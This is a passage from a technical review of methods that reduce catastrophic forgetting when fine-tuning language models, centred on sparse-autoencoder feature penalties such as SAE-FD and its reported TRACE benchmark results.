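The penalty leaves less freedom once it covers many old inputs, because different inputs activate different features. In their networks with artificial features, Wasilewski and colleagues measured each task's effective rank, roughly the number of directions its hidden states make substantial use of. Effective rank rose as the features became sparser. So a task with sparse features may use few directions on any one input but many across all its inputs, and a change to shared weights has to suit all those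 inputs.

### An example in two dimensions

Take a hidden state with two dimensions and three features, whose directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The encoder uses the same directions, with a ReLU and no bias, so the pre-activation of feature $i$ is $v_i\cdot h$. The anchor state (1, 0) has pre-activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1.

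Suppose training on a new task adds 0.4 of feature 2 to the hidden state on this old input. The state becomes (0.8, 0.35), and the dense squared error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Feature 1's activation falls from 1 to 0.8 because feature 2's direction points partly away from feature 1's. A penalty on feature 1 alone is therefore $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

The smaller number means little on its own, since dividing the dense penalty by four would have the same effect. Lowering feature 1 by 0.4 adds 0.16 under either penalty. The dense penalty is therefore the same for both changes, whereas the penalty on feature 1 is four times as large for lowering the protected feature as for adding the other one.

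The remaining 0.04 comes from superposition. The penalty for adding feature 2 is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0.25 here and would be zero if they were at right angles. Training can avoid this penalty by also raising feature 1 by 0.2. The state is then (1, 0.35), where the penalty on feature 1 is zero and the dense penalty is 0.12.

Suppose that training adds 0.8 of feature 2. The state becomes (0.6, 0.69) and the pre-activation of feature 2 rises from −0.5 to 0.3, so feature 2, which was inactive on this input, switches on. The penalty on feature 1 is 0.16, which comes entirely from the fall in feature 1's activation and not from feature 2 switching on. If training also raises feature 1 by 0.4 to compensate, the penalty is zero even though feature 2 still switches on.

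A penalty on active features alone therefore gives the model more freedom to learn the new task but protects the old one less fully. How much this matters depends on the later layers. If feature 1 stood for council proceedings and feature 2 for German text, switching on feature 2 might lead the model to write its meeting summaries in German. The penalty would not prevent this, because it covers only the features that were on for the old task, and feature 2 was off.

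There are other ways to apply a squared penalty to the same features:

| What the penalty covers | Cost of adding 0.4 of feature 2 | Cost of adding 0.8 of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| All activations, after the ReLU | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| All pre-activations, before the ReLU | 0.24 | 0.96 |

A penalty on all the activations affects feature 2 only after it has switched on. Ning and colleagues point out that an inactive feature has an activation of zero however close it is to switching on, while its pre-activation shows how close it is. For example, adding 0.4 of feature 2 raises its pre-activation from −0.5 to −0.1 but leaves its activation at zero. The version of their method that stores old data therefore penalises all but small changes in the pre-activations of every feature. Zhang and colleagues penalise changes in the active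 features and add a term that compares the direction of the whole pre-activation vector.

However, closing the gap leaves fine-tuning less freedom. The last row of the table is exactly 1.5 times the first, as it would be for any change to the hidden state, because the three directions are evenly spaced. In this dictionary, penalising every pre-activation equally is therefore the same as penalising the hidden state. A real dictionary is less symmetrical, so its features would give some directions more weight than others. Still, the selectivity in the argument comes from choosing among the features, not merely from describing the hidden state in terms of them.

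A squared penalty also depends on the absolute size of a change. If a feature with an activation of 0.2 disappears, the penalty is 0.04, the same as when a feature with an activation of 2 falls by 10 per cent. Wasilewski and colleagues found that weak features with heavy overlap faded fastest, so the penalty would be smallest for the features most at risk in their networks. Dividing each change by the feature's usual variation, as Ning and colleagues do for stored data, reduces this problem.

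### Earlier work made the network itself sparse

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) argued that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between a network's distributed representations, in which many units represent each input, and that reducing the overlap reduces forgetting. French's technique, activation sharpening, trained the hidden layer so that each input strongly activated only a few units.

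Activation sharpening reduced forgetting but did not work well on large datasets, because a small layer has few distinct sparse patterns. Ten on-off units can form 252 patterns with five units on, but only 10 with one on. *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* later reported that sparse representations make interference worse in some cases. It recommended hidden representations that use many units but are as close to orthogonal as possible.

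Sharkey and Sharkey, in *An Analysis of Catastrophic Interference* (1995), used formal analysis and simulations to work out when interference arises. They concluded that a network with close to the ideal geometry can avoid it entirely, but only for suitable training data. They also gave the 1995 warning about sparsity that Kemker and colleagues cite.

Kemker and colleagues tested a later sparse design called the fixed expansion layer, which has a large second hidden layer with sparse, fixed weights. Only some of that layer's units may send a signal to the output, so each training example updates only part of the first hidden layer. They gave it about as many trainable parameters as an ordinary network and trained both on images and sounds in three ways. The scores below are accuracy on everything learned so far, relative to a network trained on all the data at once, averaged over training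 sessions and datasets.

| What changes between sessions | Ordinary network | Fixed expansion layer |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the input values | 0.594 | 0.234 |
| One new class is added | 0.085 | 0.347 |
| Images are followed by sounds, or the reverse | 0.600 | 0.453 |

The sparse network did better only when it learned one new class at a time. It then learned each new class perfectly, but its accuracy on the original classes was still less than half that of the network trained on everything. When Kemker and colleagues let its size vary, it sometimes improved a great deal but needed forty times as much memory.

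In *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) measured how much sparsity was needed to prevent forgetting. Their model had a fixed encoder that turned each input into a long sparse vector and a linear readout that made the prediction. They trained it on a stream of data whose inputs drifted over time, then tested it on the whole range of inputs. With ordinary gradient descent, the model avoided forgetting earlier inputs only when the encoding had 9,000 features with just 40 of them active, or fewer than one in 200. Less sparse encodings reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it.

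Liu and colleagues explain that two sparse vectors can easily share at least one active feature. If two inputs each activate 40 features at random, they share 1.6 on average when there are 1,000 features, and 0.18 when there are 9,000. By the same calculation, two inputs that each activate 100 of an SAE's 16,384 features would share about 0.6. The real number is probably much higher, because features for grammar or punctuation are likely to be active on most text. Liu and colleagues instead eliminated forgetting by recalculating the affected readout weights after each new example to fit all the data so far, which worked even when the features overlapped.

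### Why a sparse layer is not enough

Sparsity reduces interference in a linear readout. Suppose the prediction is $w\cdot\phi(x)$, with a fixed encoder $\phi$. A gradient step on a new input $\tilde{x}$ changes the prediction for an old input $x$ in proportion to $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\tilde{x})$. If the two inputs share no active features, that product is zero and the old prediction stays the same.

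Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, showed that this protection can fail when the encoder also learns. Take a network with one hidden layer, where $u_i$ is the output weight of unit $i$, $z_i$ and $\tilde{z}_i$ are the unit's pre-activations on the old and new inputs, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The change in the old prediction is now proportional to

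$$\sum_i \sigma(z_i)\,\sigma(\tilde{z}_i) \;+\; (x\cdot\tilde{x}+1)\sum_i u_i^2\,\sigma'(z_i)\,\sigma'(\tilde{z}_i).$$

The first sum is the overlap between the two representations, as before. The second comes from training the encoder, and depends on the slopes of the activation function. With the tanh function, a unit whose output is zero has a slope of 1, so the second sum can be large even when the first is zero. (The printed formula takes the output weights out of the second sum, which does not affect this conclusion.)

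Lan and colleagues conclude that a network needs sparse gradients as well as sparse representations. They designed a bell-shaped activation function whose value and slope are both close to zero for most inputs. In reinforcement learning, networks with this function forgot less and performed as well as or better than standard ones when memory for past experience was very limited.

Their objection is weaker for ReLU units, because an inactive one has a slope of zero. If two inputs activate no units in common, both sums are zero. But in a deeper network, the two inputs may still interfere through the lower layers they share.

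All these designs tried to prevent a new task's gradient from disturbing the old task. A penalty on SAE features instead adds a second gradient that pushes the protected features back. The hidden states remain dense, so the network avoids the loss of capacity that comes with sparse hidden layers, but the new task's gradient can disturb old features as much as before. The SAE's sparsity therefore does not guarantee that the old task is protected. How well the old task survives depends on which inputs and features the penalty covers and how strong the penalty is.

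### How many features a neuron involves

Ning and colleagues looked for evidence of the selectivity argument in Gemma-2 9B, an open language model. They compared SAE features with MLP neurons, the individual units in each layer's feed-forward block. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, its output direction, to the hidden state, scaled by its activation.

When each neuron's output direction was broken down into SAE features, the median neuron involved between 500 and 1,350 of the SAE's 16,384 features, depending on the layer. If EWC protects that neuron's weights for one task and the next task has to change one of those features, the penalty may resist the change.

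A high count is partly expected, though. The hidden state has 3,584 dimensions, and the SAE learned to rebuild whole hidden states, which combine the outputs of many neurons. A few of its features may describe any single neuron's output poorly, and even a random direction would probably need many features. The count would be stronger evidence if random directions needed far more.

Ning and colleagues then ran two tests on pairs of tasks from TRACE and from MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks:

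| Test | Benchmark | SAE features | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | TRACE | 0.882 | 0.498 |
| | MedCL | 0.866 | 0.502 |
| Collateral ratio (1 is unselective, lower is better) | TRACE | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| | MedCL | 0.61 | 0.96 |

### The separability test

In the separability test, Ning and colleagues checked whether a unit's direction predicts which of two tasks the unit is relevant to. For each task, they took the 5 per cent of SAE features with the highest average activation and the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest Fisher importance, the score that EWC uses. They represented each feature by its decoder direction and each neuron by its output direction, so that both were vectors in the same space. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the task from the direction and tested it on units that were not in the training data.

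The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random unit from one task above a random unit from the other. It was 0.87 to 0.88 for SAE features and no better than guessing for neurons. The three TRACE pairs were Python code with German news, the two arithmetic sets, and Chinese stance detection with central bank texts.

The comparison ranks features by activation but neurons by Fisher importance. Ranking by activation selects features that describe the input, such as code features on the Python task and German features on the news task. Fisher importance selects neurons whose weights strongly affect the loss, and many of these may serve general functions that both tasks need. The gap could therefore come partly from the ranking criteria and not only from the kind of unit. Ranking both kinds by activation, or both by their effect on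 the loss, would separate these two explanations.

The selectivity argument also depends on two tasks using different features, which the AUC does not directly measure. The classifier can succeed on new units only if each task's features point in similar directions. If two tasks used entirely separate features with randomly scattered directions, the AUC would be near 0.5, but a penalty could still protect one task's features and leave the other's free. The neurons' score of 0.5 therefore does not show that the two tasks use the same neurons.

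The headline figures also pool the SAE features from layers 9, 20 and 31. Within single layers the average AUC was lower, at 0.67 in layer 9 and 0.75 in layer 31. Individual AUCs ranged from 0.57 for the two arithmetic sets in layer 9 to 0.89 for Python and German news in layer 20. Pooling gives the classifier more training examples, which may explain part of the difference. The same feature can also have a similar direction in several layers, so one copy might end up in the training set and another in the test set, which would inflate the pooled score.

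Even the single-layer averages are well above chance, so features active on the same task tend to point in related directions. This tendency is weakest for similar tasks.

### The collateral test

The second test measures how much protecting one task also restricts another. Ning and colleagues took the output directions of the neurons most important to task A and treated the space they span as protected. A feature's exposure is the fraction of its decoder direction's length that lies in this space. The collateral ratio is the exposure of task B's features divided by the exposure of task A's features. A ratio of 1 means protecting task A restricts both tasks equally.

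With the three directions from the earlier example, a protected neuron whose output direction is (0.5, 0.87) lies 60 degrees from both feature 1 and feature 2. Each feature has an exposure of 0.5, so the ratio is 1. If the protected direction is feature 1 itself, feature 1 has an exposure of 1 and feature 2 has an exposure of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5.

In Gemma-2 9B, protecting neurons gave ratios of 0.91 on TRACE and 0.96 on MedCL. For feature protection, Ning and colleagues calculated a similar ratio from the overlap between the two tasks' most active features and found 0.43 on TRACE and 0.61 on MedCL. The gap between neuron and feature protection was smaller on MedCL, where the tasks share biomedical concepts.

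The test favours SAE features because it measures both kinds of protection by their effect on features. When the protected units are features, task A's own features have the highest possible exposure. When the protected units are neurons, the test measures their effect on features rather than on neurons. If it instead measured how much each kind of protection restricted another task's neurons, protecting neurons might look like the selective option. Measuring in features is reasonable if SAE features are closer to the concepts the model uses, but the test does not establish that they are.

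Exposure also overstates how much EWC restricts a feature. The test protects only 5 per cent of the neurons, and training on the new task could still change an exposed feature through other neurons that write along the same direction.

The ratios for SAE features are also far from zero. If they represent the share of features that two tasks have in common, 43 per cent of one task's most active features on TRACE are also among the other's, compared with only 5 per cent for two random selections of 5 per cent of the features. The first step of the argument would then be only partly true, even for tasks as different as those in TRACE. Ranking features by average activation probably increases the overlap, because it favours features that are active on almost any text.

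Ning and colleagues use the ratios to explain why EWC did not work well in their experiments. With a very strong penalty ($\lambda = 10^4$), the model kept 99 per cent of each task's score on average, but its mean score just after learning a task was only 0.41. With the penalty they selected ($\lambda = 10^2$), that mean was 0.58, but the model kept only 90 per cent. If protecting old tasks restricts learning on new ones almost as much, no value of $\lambda$ lets the model do well on both. This explanation fits the results, but so would many others, because almost any strong enough penalty prevents learning. Ning and colleagues note that neither test rules out other factors.

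### Neurons are not hidden states

Both tests compare SAE features with neurons, so they are relevant to the case against EWC. They are much less useful for deciding whether to penalise drift in SAE features or in raw hidden states, because a penalty on the whole hidden state protects every direction instead of selecting neurons. Every feature therefore has an exposure of 1, and the collateral ratio is 1 by definition.

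A dense penalty can be selective without an SAE, however. Gradient-projection methods, for example, use the hidden states to find which directions to protect, then restrict training to changes that leave the representations of old tasks intact. In the two-dimensional example, one could penalise drift only along the anchor state's direction, (1, 0). This would penalise every change exactly as much as the penalty on feature 1 does.

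The two penalties differ when several features are active at once. Suppose the anchor contains equal amounts of features 1 and 2, which makes it (0.5, 0.87), and training replaces 0.2 of feature 1 with 0.2 of feature 2. This drift is at right angles to the anchor, so a penalty along the anchor's direction is zero. A penalty on the two active features is 0.18, because the activation of feature 1 falls by 0.3 and that of feature 2 rises by 0.3. Protecting more dense directions would also penalise this change, so an SAE has an advantage only if it chooses better directions than a dense method would. Measuring that advantage requires experiments that replace the sparse features with another basis and keep the rest of the method the same.

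## Matching stored sparse features: the SAE-FD method

SAE-FD (sparse autoencoder feature distillation) applies the selectivity argument to anchors, which are stored inputs and hidden states from old tasks. Zhang and colleagues train the SAE once, on the original language model, and keep it frozen throughout the sequence of tasks.

### Training the SAE

All the hidden states come from the output of the feed-forward block (MLP) in the model's last layer. To collect them, Zhang and colleagues ran the original model on up to 2,000 texts from each of eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopaedia entries and questions. They kept only the vector at the last token of each text.

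Their encoder is a variant of the gated design. With $h$ for the hidden state and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for the decoder's bias, it computes

$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(W_{\mathrm{gate}}(h-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{gate}}\big), \qquad m = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

$$p = g\odot m, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(p).$$

Here $p$ holds the pre-activations, $f$ holds the feature activations, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A sigmoid is always greater than zero, so the gate can shrink a feature but can't switch it off. A feature is active whenever its entry in $m$ is positive, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gate as determining which features are active.

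Training minimised the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty weighted at 0.001. The SAE explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in held-out activations from the same kind of text. However, it had to learn 32,768 features from at most about 16,000 vectors, so many features may have had very few examples or none. Those vectors all came from last tokens, whereas SAE-FD applies the SAE to every token of the old tasks' texts, which include Python code and German news. The SAE's reconstructions of TRACE texts were less accurate even before fine-tuning.

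Zhang and colleagues do not report how many features are active on a typical token, or whether individual features have a clear meaning. Both matter for the selectivity argument. If half the features were active on every token, a penalty on the active ones would leave little free to change during fine-tuning.

### Storing anchors

Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the model on each task with LoRA on the attention matrices of every layer. After each task, they choose 200 of its 5,000 training examples as anchors and store the last MLP's output at every token.

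The anchors contain dense states, which the SAE encodes again each time they are used in training. This saves space because a dense state takes 8 KB per token at 16-bit precision, while its 32,768 pre-activations would take 64 KB. The anchors for one task take about 0.8 GB, which implies roughly 500 tokens per anchor. Those for the first seven tasks take 5.6 GB.

At each training step on a later task, the model also processes one batch of anchors, drawn at random from all earlier tasks. By the eighth task, each earlier task supplies about a seventh of the anchors.

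Each anchor records the model at the end of that anchor's task. No anchor records the original model, so the model trains on the first task without a penalty. The method therefore does not directly protect abilities the model had before the first task, such as the school mathematics that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost in the TRACE experiments. Zhang and colleagues did not test such abilities.

The choice of layer also limits the protection. LoRA does not change the MLP weights here, so drift in the last MLP's output comes from changes to the attention layers, and the penalty's gradient reaches all of them. But the model's prediction depends on the sum of that output and everything the earlier layers have added to the hidden state, so the prediction could change even if the last MLP's output stayed the same.

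### The two distillation losses

For one token of an anchor, let $p^{\mathrm{old}}$ be the pre-activations of the stored state and $p^{\mathrm{now}}$ those of the current state. The cosine loss measures how far the whole vector has turned:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cos}} = 1 - \frac{p^{\mathrm{now}}\cdot p^{\mathrm{old}}}{\lVert p^{\mathrm{now}}\rVert\,\lVert p^{\mathrm{old}}\rVert}.$$

The magnitude loss is the mean squared change in the features that were active in the stored state. If $A$ is the set of those features,

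$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mag}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\big(p^{\mathrm{now}}_k - p^{\mathrm{old}}_k\big)^2, \qquad A = \{k : f^{\mathrm{old}}_k > 0\}.$$

The distillation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FD}}$ is the sum of the two losses, averaged over the tokens in the batch. The cosine loss skips tokens whose stored vector is very short, because its direction is unstable.

The cosine loss ignores overall size, so doubling every pre-activation would leave it at zero. The magnitude loss is meant to penalise such changes. The two losses have equal weight in the sum, but the cosine loss can't exceed 2, while the magnitude loss depends on the size of the model's activations. Their balance may therefore differ between models.

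Suppose an SAE has four features with stored pre-activations of 1.0, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.4, so the first two are active. If training lowers the first to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the magnitude loss is $(0.2^2 + 0)/2 = 0.02$ and the cosine loss is 0.006. If training also raises the third feature from −0.2 to 0.3, which activates it, the cosine loss rises to 0.106, but the magnitude loss is still 0.02 because the third feature was not active before.

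### Why the losses use pre-activations

Both losses compare pre-activations, the values before the ReLU, because the ReLU can block the gradient. Suppose a protected feature's pre-activation falls from 0.5 to −0.1. Its activation is now zero and stays zero under small weight changes, so a penalty on activations would increase but provide no gradient to restore the feature. A penalty on pre-activations would still provide a gradient, so it can restore the feature.

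As a side effect, SAE-FD is only partly selective, because the cosine loss covers every feature, whether or not the old task used it. Only the magnitude loss leaves inactive features unconstrained, though Zhang and colleagues write that they are left entirely unconstrained. Inactive features could dominate the cosine. For example, if 100 features had pre-activations of 1 and the other 32,668 had pre-activations of −0.1, the inactive ones would account for 77 per cent of the vector's squared length.

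### The adaptive weight

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FD}}$. Instead of fixing $\lambda$, Zhang and colleagues adjust it so that the weighted penalty makes up a target share $\rho$ of the total. The value that would achieve this exactly is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FD}}}.$$

They use $\rho = 0.15$, so $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is about 0.176. With a task loss of 2.0 and a distillation loss of 0.05, $\lambda^*$ is about 7.1. If the task loss later falls to 0.4 and the distillation loss rises to 0.1, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.7. In both cases, the weighted penalty is 15 per cent of the total loss.

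To avoid sudden jumps, $\lambda$ moves only 5 per cent of the way toward $\lambda^*$ at each step, after limiting $\lambda^*$ to between 0.2 and 10:

$$\lambda \leftarrow 0.95\,\lambda + 0.05\,\mathrm{clip}(\lambda^*,\,0.2,\,10).$$

If $\lambda^*$ fell from 7.1 to 0.7 and stayed there, $\lambda$ would take about 14 steps to cover half the distance.

Under this rule, doubling the distillation loss halves $\lambda^*$, so the weight is smaller for a model that has drifted further. If the distillation loss is the square of some drift $d$, a fixed weight gives a pull toward the old states proportional to $d$. With $\lambda = \lambda^*$, the pull is proportional to $1/d$, so it is ten times as strong at a drift of 0.1 as at a drift of 1. The limits on $\lambda$ and the gradual updates soften this effect, but the pull is still strongest when the model is close to its old states.

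The weights on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat varied widely:

| Task being learned | Passes over the data | $\lambda$ at the start | $\lambda$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC | 3 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| MeetingBank | 7 | 10.0 | 4.80 |
| Py150 | 5 | 10.0 | 0.97 |
| ScienceQA | 3 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| NumGLUE-cm | 5 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| NumGLUE-ds | 5 | 4.9 | 0.44 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high starting values to the high task loss at the beginning of a new task. The distillation loss must also contribute, because the model has barely drifted from its most recent anchors then. They also suggest that $\lambda$ falls quickly on short tasks and stays high on long ones. That pattern does not fit ScienceQA, where $\lambda$ ended at 3.3 after three passes, or NumGLUE-cm, where it ended at 0.20 after five.

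### Results on TRACE

After the eight TRACE tasks, SAE-FD had an AA of 52.70 and a BWT of −0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 53.50 and −0.69 on Vicuna-7B, and 57.80 and −1.63 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model had its own SAE.

On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the largest loss was on ScienceQA, which fell 3.6 points, from 82.4 to 78.8, by the end of the next task. ScienceQA also lost the most on Vicuna-7B, falling 3.0 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that features for multi-step reasoning may be harder to preserve, but their scoring checks only the letter at the start of the answer, so the results don't show whether the reasoning suffered.

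The other changes on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat ranged from a loss of 1.8 points on NumGLUE-ds to a gain of 2.4 on NumGLUE-cm. Zhang and colleagues report 500 test examples for every task, but all their NumGLUE-cm scores are multiples of 1/81, so that test set probably had 81 questions, which would make the gain only two more correct answers. Without that gain, BWT would have been −0.81 instead of −0.46.

The most informative comparison is on Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of it themselves, with the same number of passes over each task. Plain LoRA, the unprotected run from the opening table, had an AA of 40.2 and a BWT of −15.4. LoRA with replay of old examples reached 49.7 and −3.8, and SAE-FD reached 53.4 and −0.7. The table compares the two protected runs.

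| Task | Replay: just after learning | Replay: end | SAE-FD: just after learning | SAE-FD: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 51.6 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 48.2 |
| FOMC | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 71.6 |
| MeetingBank | 60.3 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
| Py150 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| ScienceQA | 88.4 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| NumGLUE-cm | 34.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| NumGLUE-ds | 55.1 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
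| 20Minuten | 19.5 | 19.5 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

The improvement over plain LoRA is far too large to be due to chance in one run. The MeetingBank score fell by 2.0 points with SAE-FD and 46.6 with plain LoRA. The penalty did not noticeably hinder new learning, since the average score just after learning a task was 54.1 with SAE-FD and 53.7 with plain LoRA.

SAE-FD's lead over replay is less secure. Half of the 3.7-point AA gap comes from NumGLUE-cm, and most of the difference on that task already existed just after the model learned it. SAE-FD forgot less than replay on every task but did not always finish with a higher score. On ScienceQA, replay finished 4.4 points ahead despite losing 8.6 points to forgetting.

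SAE-FD also took 1.85 times as long to train in total as plain LoRA, compared with 1.12 times for replay. From the second task onward, most tasks took about twice as long as with plain LoRA, as expected when every step also processes a batch of anchors. The extra time per step does not grow with the number of old tasks, because the batch stays the same size, but storage grows by 0.8 GB per task.

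### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues varied the losses, the weighting rule, the number of anchors and the target share on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. AA combines how well the model learned each task with how much it forgot. To separate the two, the last column gives the average score just after learning each task, which for eight tasks equals $\mathrm{AA} - \tfrac{7}{8}\mathrm{BWT}$.

| Setting | AA | BWT | Average just after learning |
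|---|---|---|---|
| Default (both losses, adaptive weight, 200 anchors, share 0.15) | 52.70 | −0.46 | 53.1 |
| Cosine loss only | 51.29 | −0.51 | 51.7 |
| Magnitude loss only | 52.57 | −0.84 | 53.3 |
| Fixed weight of 1.0 | 51.41 | −2.38 | 53.5 |
| 50 anchors per task | 52.43 | −1.45 | 53.7 |
| 100 anchors per task | 51.65 | −0.66 | 52.2 |
| 400 anchors per task | 53.45 | −0.22 | 53.6 |
| Target share 0.05 | 51.50 | −0.94 | 52.3 |
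| Target share 0.10 | 52.09 | +0.06 | 52.0 |
| Target share 0.25 | 53.07 | −0.51 | 53.5 |
| Target share 0.35 | 54.35 | +0.63 | 53.8 |

The clearest pattern is that more anchors meant less forgetting. BWT improved from −1.45 with 50 anchors per task to −0.22 with 400. This is plausible because a larger sample covers more of what the model did on the old task.

The effects of the two losses are harder to separate. With the cosine loss alone, the model forgot almost as little as with both, but it learned the new tasks less well. With the magnitude loss alone, it learned them slightly better and forgot slightly more. This fits the selectivity argument, because the cosine loss constrains every feature and the magnitude loss only those that were active. But the differences in BWT are at most 0.4 points, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds on TRACE.

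The table gives some idea of how much results can vary by chance. Going from 50 anchors to 100 lowered the average just after learning by 1.5 points, and going to 200 raised it by 0.9, with no obvious reason for either change. BWT was also better with a target share of 0.10 than with 0.15 or 0.25. For SAE-FD on Mistral-7B, Zhang and colleagues report an AA of 57.80 in their main results and 57.13 in an ablation, without explaining the difference.

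The fixed weight of 1.0 led to clearly more forgetting, with a BWT of −2.38. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting the weight is critical, but they tested only one fixed value. The adaptive weight was above 1.0 for much of training, so a higher average weight might explain the improvement just as well. Runs with fixed weights of 3 or 5 would distinguish between the two explanations.

The highest target share, 0.35, gave the best AA and BWT. The average just after learning rose with the share, from about 52 to 54, so these tests did not reach the point where stronger protection interferes with new learning. The method may need a larger share than its default.

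### Baselines from other papers

Zhang and colleagues rank SAE-FD first among fourteen methods on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but the other thirteen results come from earlier papers. Nine match results in *TreeLoRA* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2025), whose method groups tasks with similar gradients so they can share low-rank corrections. Three match results in *SEEKR* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024), whose method replays old examples and penalises changes in selected attention patterns.

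The remaining baseline, GORP, is the strongest, with an AA of 50.40 and a BWT of −0.70. *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes it as combining full and low-rank updates within a low-rank gradient space. According to Zhang and colleagues, GORP's result comes from one pass over each task, whereas SAE-FD made three to seven. The extra training might account for some of SAE-FD's 2.3-point lead in AA. Its 0.24-point lead in BWT is smaller than the effect of two NumGLUE-cm questions.

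The other borrowed results also come from different set-ups. Qian and colleagues trained their LoRA baselines for as many passes as SAE-FD, but trained TreeLoRA itself for fewer than half as many and ran EWC without LoRA. They scored the German task with SARI, a text simplification measure on which models in the TRACE experiments typically scored about 40. Zhang and colleagues instead used an overlap measure, on which SAE-FD scored 22.5. This difference in measures probably lowers SAE-FD's AA by about two points relative to these baselines. He and colleagues trained on a version of TRACE whose answers include written reasoning.

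Such differences can matter more than the choice of method. For plain sequential LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Wang and colleagues report an AA of 12.7, while Qian and colleagues report 34.3. Zhang and colleagues use 34.3 in their main table but compare their other settings with 38.2. For EWC, Zhang and colleagues use the AA of 42.4 from Qian and colleagues, while He and colleagues report 48.2. This 5.8-point gap is more than twice SAE-FD's lead over GORP.

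Random variation adds further uncertainty. Over three runs by Qian and colleagues on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, TreeLoRA's standard deviation was 1.0 in AA and 0.4 in BWT. If SAE-FD varies as much, its lead of 9.2 points over TreeLoRA is well beyond chance, but its lead over GORP in BWT could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in training call for caution. They also used only one task order on TRACE, and in experiments by He and colleagues, a second order lowered EWC's AA by 3.7 points.

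### Access to old data

Zhang and colleagues present SAE-FD as a regularisation method and compare it mainly with other regularisation methods. Unlike EWC, Learning without Forgetting and O-LoRA (which restricts each task's low-rank update to directions at right angles to earlier ones), SAE-FD stores old inputs, keeping 4 per cent of them. It does not train on the old answers again, but someone who has to delete the old data could not use it, so Li and Hoiem's reasons for avoiding replay also apply to it.

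Replay methods are the more natural comparison, and SAE-FD does not lead them in AA:

| Method | Old data kept | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat: AA (BWT) | Vicuna-7B: AA (BWT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-FD | 4% | 52.70 (−0.46) | 53.50 (−0.69) |
| SEEKR | 1% | 54.99 (−2.61) | 55.78 (−2.64) |
| SEEKR | 10% | 58.27 (+0.11) | 57.54 (+0.47) |

With 1 per cent of the old data, SEEKR had a higher AA than SAE-FD on both models but also more forgetting. With 10 per cent, it did better on both measures. Zhang and colleagues report only the 1 per cent result for Vicuna, in an appendix, and leave SEEKR out of their LLaMA-2 comparison.

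This comparison isn't fair either, because He and colleagues trained all the model's weights rather than a low-rank correction and used answers with written reasoning, which probably helped them. Even without protection, their full fine-tuning of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reached an AA of 47.63. SEEKR with 1 per cent of the data scored 7.4 points above that baseline, while SAE-FD scored 14.5 points above the plain LoRA baseline of 38.2. A fair test would give SAE-FD and SEEKR the same anchors, answers and trainable weights.

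### The four-task benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also tested SAE-FD on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with four text-classification tasks in three random orders. Its mean AA was 88.25, ranging from 87.90 to 88.55 across orders, and its BWT was −0.89. The best published result in their table is 81.1, but their own plain LoRA run, which had no protection against forgetting, reached 85.62. Most of SAE-FD's apparent lead over earlier methods must therefore come from differences in training or scoring, as they partly acknowledge.

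SAE-FD raised AA by 2.6 points over their own plain LoRA baseline and improved BWT from −4.71 to −0.89. These tasks may also suit the SAE unusually well. Wang and colleagues describe the best-known benchmark of this kind as five datasets of news, reviews, encyclopaedia entries and questions, and the SAE was trained partly on text from all five. If the four tasks come from that set, the SAE had already been trained on similar text before fine-tuning began, which was not true of the code and German news in TRACE.

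## Protecting some features and freeing others: budgets and floors

SAE-FD relies on stored inputs from old tasks. In June 2026, Ning and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the new task's data. Their November revision adds a variant that stores old inputs and a rerun of SAE-FD on newer models for comparison.

SAE-FD protects the features that an old task used. The data-free variant instead allows changes to the features that the new task uses, while the others should stay as they were in the original model.

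For Gemma-2 9B, Ning and colleagues used three existing SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. These SAEs encode the hidden states at layers 9, 20 and 31. The hidden states include everything that the earlier layers have added, whereas SAE-FD was designed for the output of a single MLP.

### Building the mask

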